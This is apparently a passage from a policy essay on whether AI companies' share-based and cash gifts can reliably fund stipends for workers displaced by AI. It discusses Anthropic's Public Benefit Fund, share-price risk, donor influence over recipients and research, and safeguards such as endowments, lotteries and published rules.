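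In less than two weeks, the shares fell 24% from their first close, then rose 44% from that low. If the 5% stake was worth $65 billion on the first day, it fell to about $49 billion and then rose to $71 billion.

A fund that size could pay thousands of stipends at any of these prices. A small charity would have more trouble. Suppose the AI Dividend had received 30,900 Anthropic shares on the first day, when they were worth $3 million, and had promised 250 people a year of payments. If it had waited a week and sold at the lowest price, it would have raised less than $2.3 million, enough to pay only 190 of them.

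AI shares may be good insurance for workers over ten years. If AI replaces a lot of people, AI companies should do well, and a fund that owns their shares should have more money when more people need it. But the shares did not provide that insurance in November, when technology shares had been falling for weeks and the job cuts that employers blamed on AI rose from 1,265 to 20,992. A company's shares can fall because investors worry about its spending or its competitors, even while the workers replaced by AI still need money.

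Under Anthropic's plan, the board can add shares to the fund when the company's value rises, but the company has announced no similar measure for when the value falls.

Cash gifts depend on how well the company does, too. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and data centers. It has $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it is not short of money now. If it ever ran short, it would still have to pay for the data centers it had contracted for, but it could stop giving to charity immediately.

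### Who chooses the recipients and the questions

Donors normally decide what their money is for, and those seeking it adjust their plans to fit. If the AI Dividend's organisers redesigned it to suit Anthropic's research fund, for example, the programme would reflect Anthropic's interests more than the needs of the people it was meant to help.

Companies also have reasons to prefer some recipients to others. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on stock market listings, told CNBC that the timing of Anthropic's fund was "beneficial from an image perspective" (Liu (2026), in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). She thought people could see the fund favourably if it paid for retraining or helped workers find new jobs. A truck driver who learns to build software makes a better story for an AI company than a father who uses the money to spend more time with his son, though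 the father may need the money just as much.

Relying on company money may also influence research on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation is funding studies in this area, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Senator Sanders's bill would halve the Foundation's stake. Researchers who hope for another grant may not want to write a study that could persuade Congress to pass the bill, even if nobody at the Foundation discourages them.

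The Foundation has, however, raised awkward subjects. Siddarth and Zaremba want researchers to find out whether AI's gains go to workers or to companies' profits, and they list taxes on capital and on windfall profits among the ideas worth testing. These are the right questions, and some of the answers could be bad for OpenAI. The Foundation would best show its independence by funding a grantee again after it published such an answer.

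Taking the decisions away from companies doesn't guarantee that someone else will make them fairly. Petrillo had sole control of the musicians' first fund, and Berliner says many big-city musicians thought he used it to win re-election. Similarly, the AI Dividend's staff choose its recipients, and the organisers' networks probably affect who applies.

### Asking for money while campaigning against the donor

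A company might refuse to fund the AI Dividend because What We Will campaigns against how the industry uses AI. If a company did give, the organisers might criticise it less to keep the money, perhaps without admitting this to themselves. They have only about $300,000 in known funding, so they would find it very hard to ignore the wishes of a donor who gave ten times as much.

Petrillo's union could take the record companies' money and still fight them, because a contract required the companies to pay. A gift gives the organisers no such protection, though a signed multi-year pledge would give them some.

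The law that ended Petrillo's fund could also matter here, because it restricts what employers can give to organisations that represent their workers. What We Will isn't a union, but it has organised laid-off Amazon workers, so Amazon's lawyers would probably look closely at any gift to it. Here too, a grant to the Fund for Guaranteed Income restricted to stipends would carry less risk, and What We Will could continue to campaign.

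That separation helps only to a point, because a company that dislikes What We Will's campaigns may not care which of the two partners receives the money.

### How endowments and published rules could help

A company could remove most of these risks by giving enough money at once and giving up control of it. The donor could not then withdraw the money because of a bad quarter or an unfriendly campaign. If the Fund for Guaranteed Income had a $75 million endowment and spent 4% of it each year, it could pay 250 people $12,000 a year, and reasonable investment returns would sustain the endowment. The $75 million is 25 times a single $3 million gift, but little more than 0.1% of the stake that Anthropic plans to put in its own fund.

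An endowment of AI shares would help only if the charity sold most of them, because its stipends would otherwise still depend on Anthropic's share price. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would mean missing out if Anthropic's value tripled, but it would protect the stipends if Anthropic failed, which matters more to people who need to pay rent every month.

The organisers could protect recipients even without an endowment by setting aside the full $12,000 in cash before promising someone a year of support. The programme would grow more slowly, but a fall in share prices could not interrupt anyone's payments.

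Published rules could deal with favouritism. The charity could state who qualifies, choose among them by lottery and bar donors from picking or rejecting anyone. Researchers could keep the right to publish whatever they found. The rules could also require donors to give a year's notice before stopping payments, so that staff have time to finish supporting the current group.

A rule could set the size of the gift. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that public schemes might adjust companies' contributions according to signs such as job losses, and a company could do the same voluntarily. If one had promised $100 for every job cut that US employers blamed on AI, it would have owed about $14 million for the first 11 months of 2026, enough to support nearly 1,200 people for a year. AI companies could not easily manipulate the count, since other employers make most of the announcements. But the count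 varies widely from month to month. The company would have owed $126,500 for October and $2.1 million for November, so it would make sense to base each payment on a full year's count.

Anthropic will still control its Public Benefit Fund, so it could publish excellent rules this year and replace them next year. The record companies could not change the terms for musicians in this way, because the royalties went to an independent trustee. Anthropic says it will publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months, and it could still give some of the shares to a trustee whom both the company and displaced workers trust.
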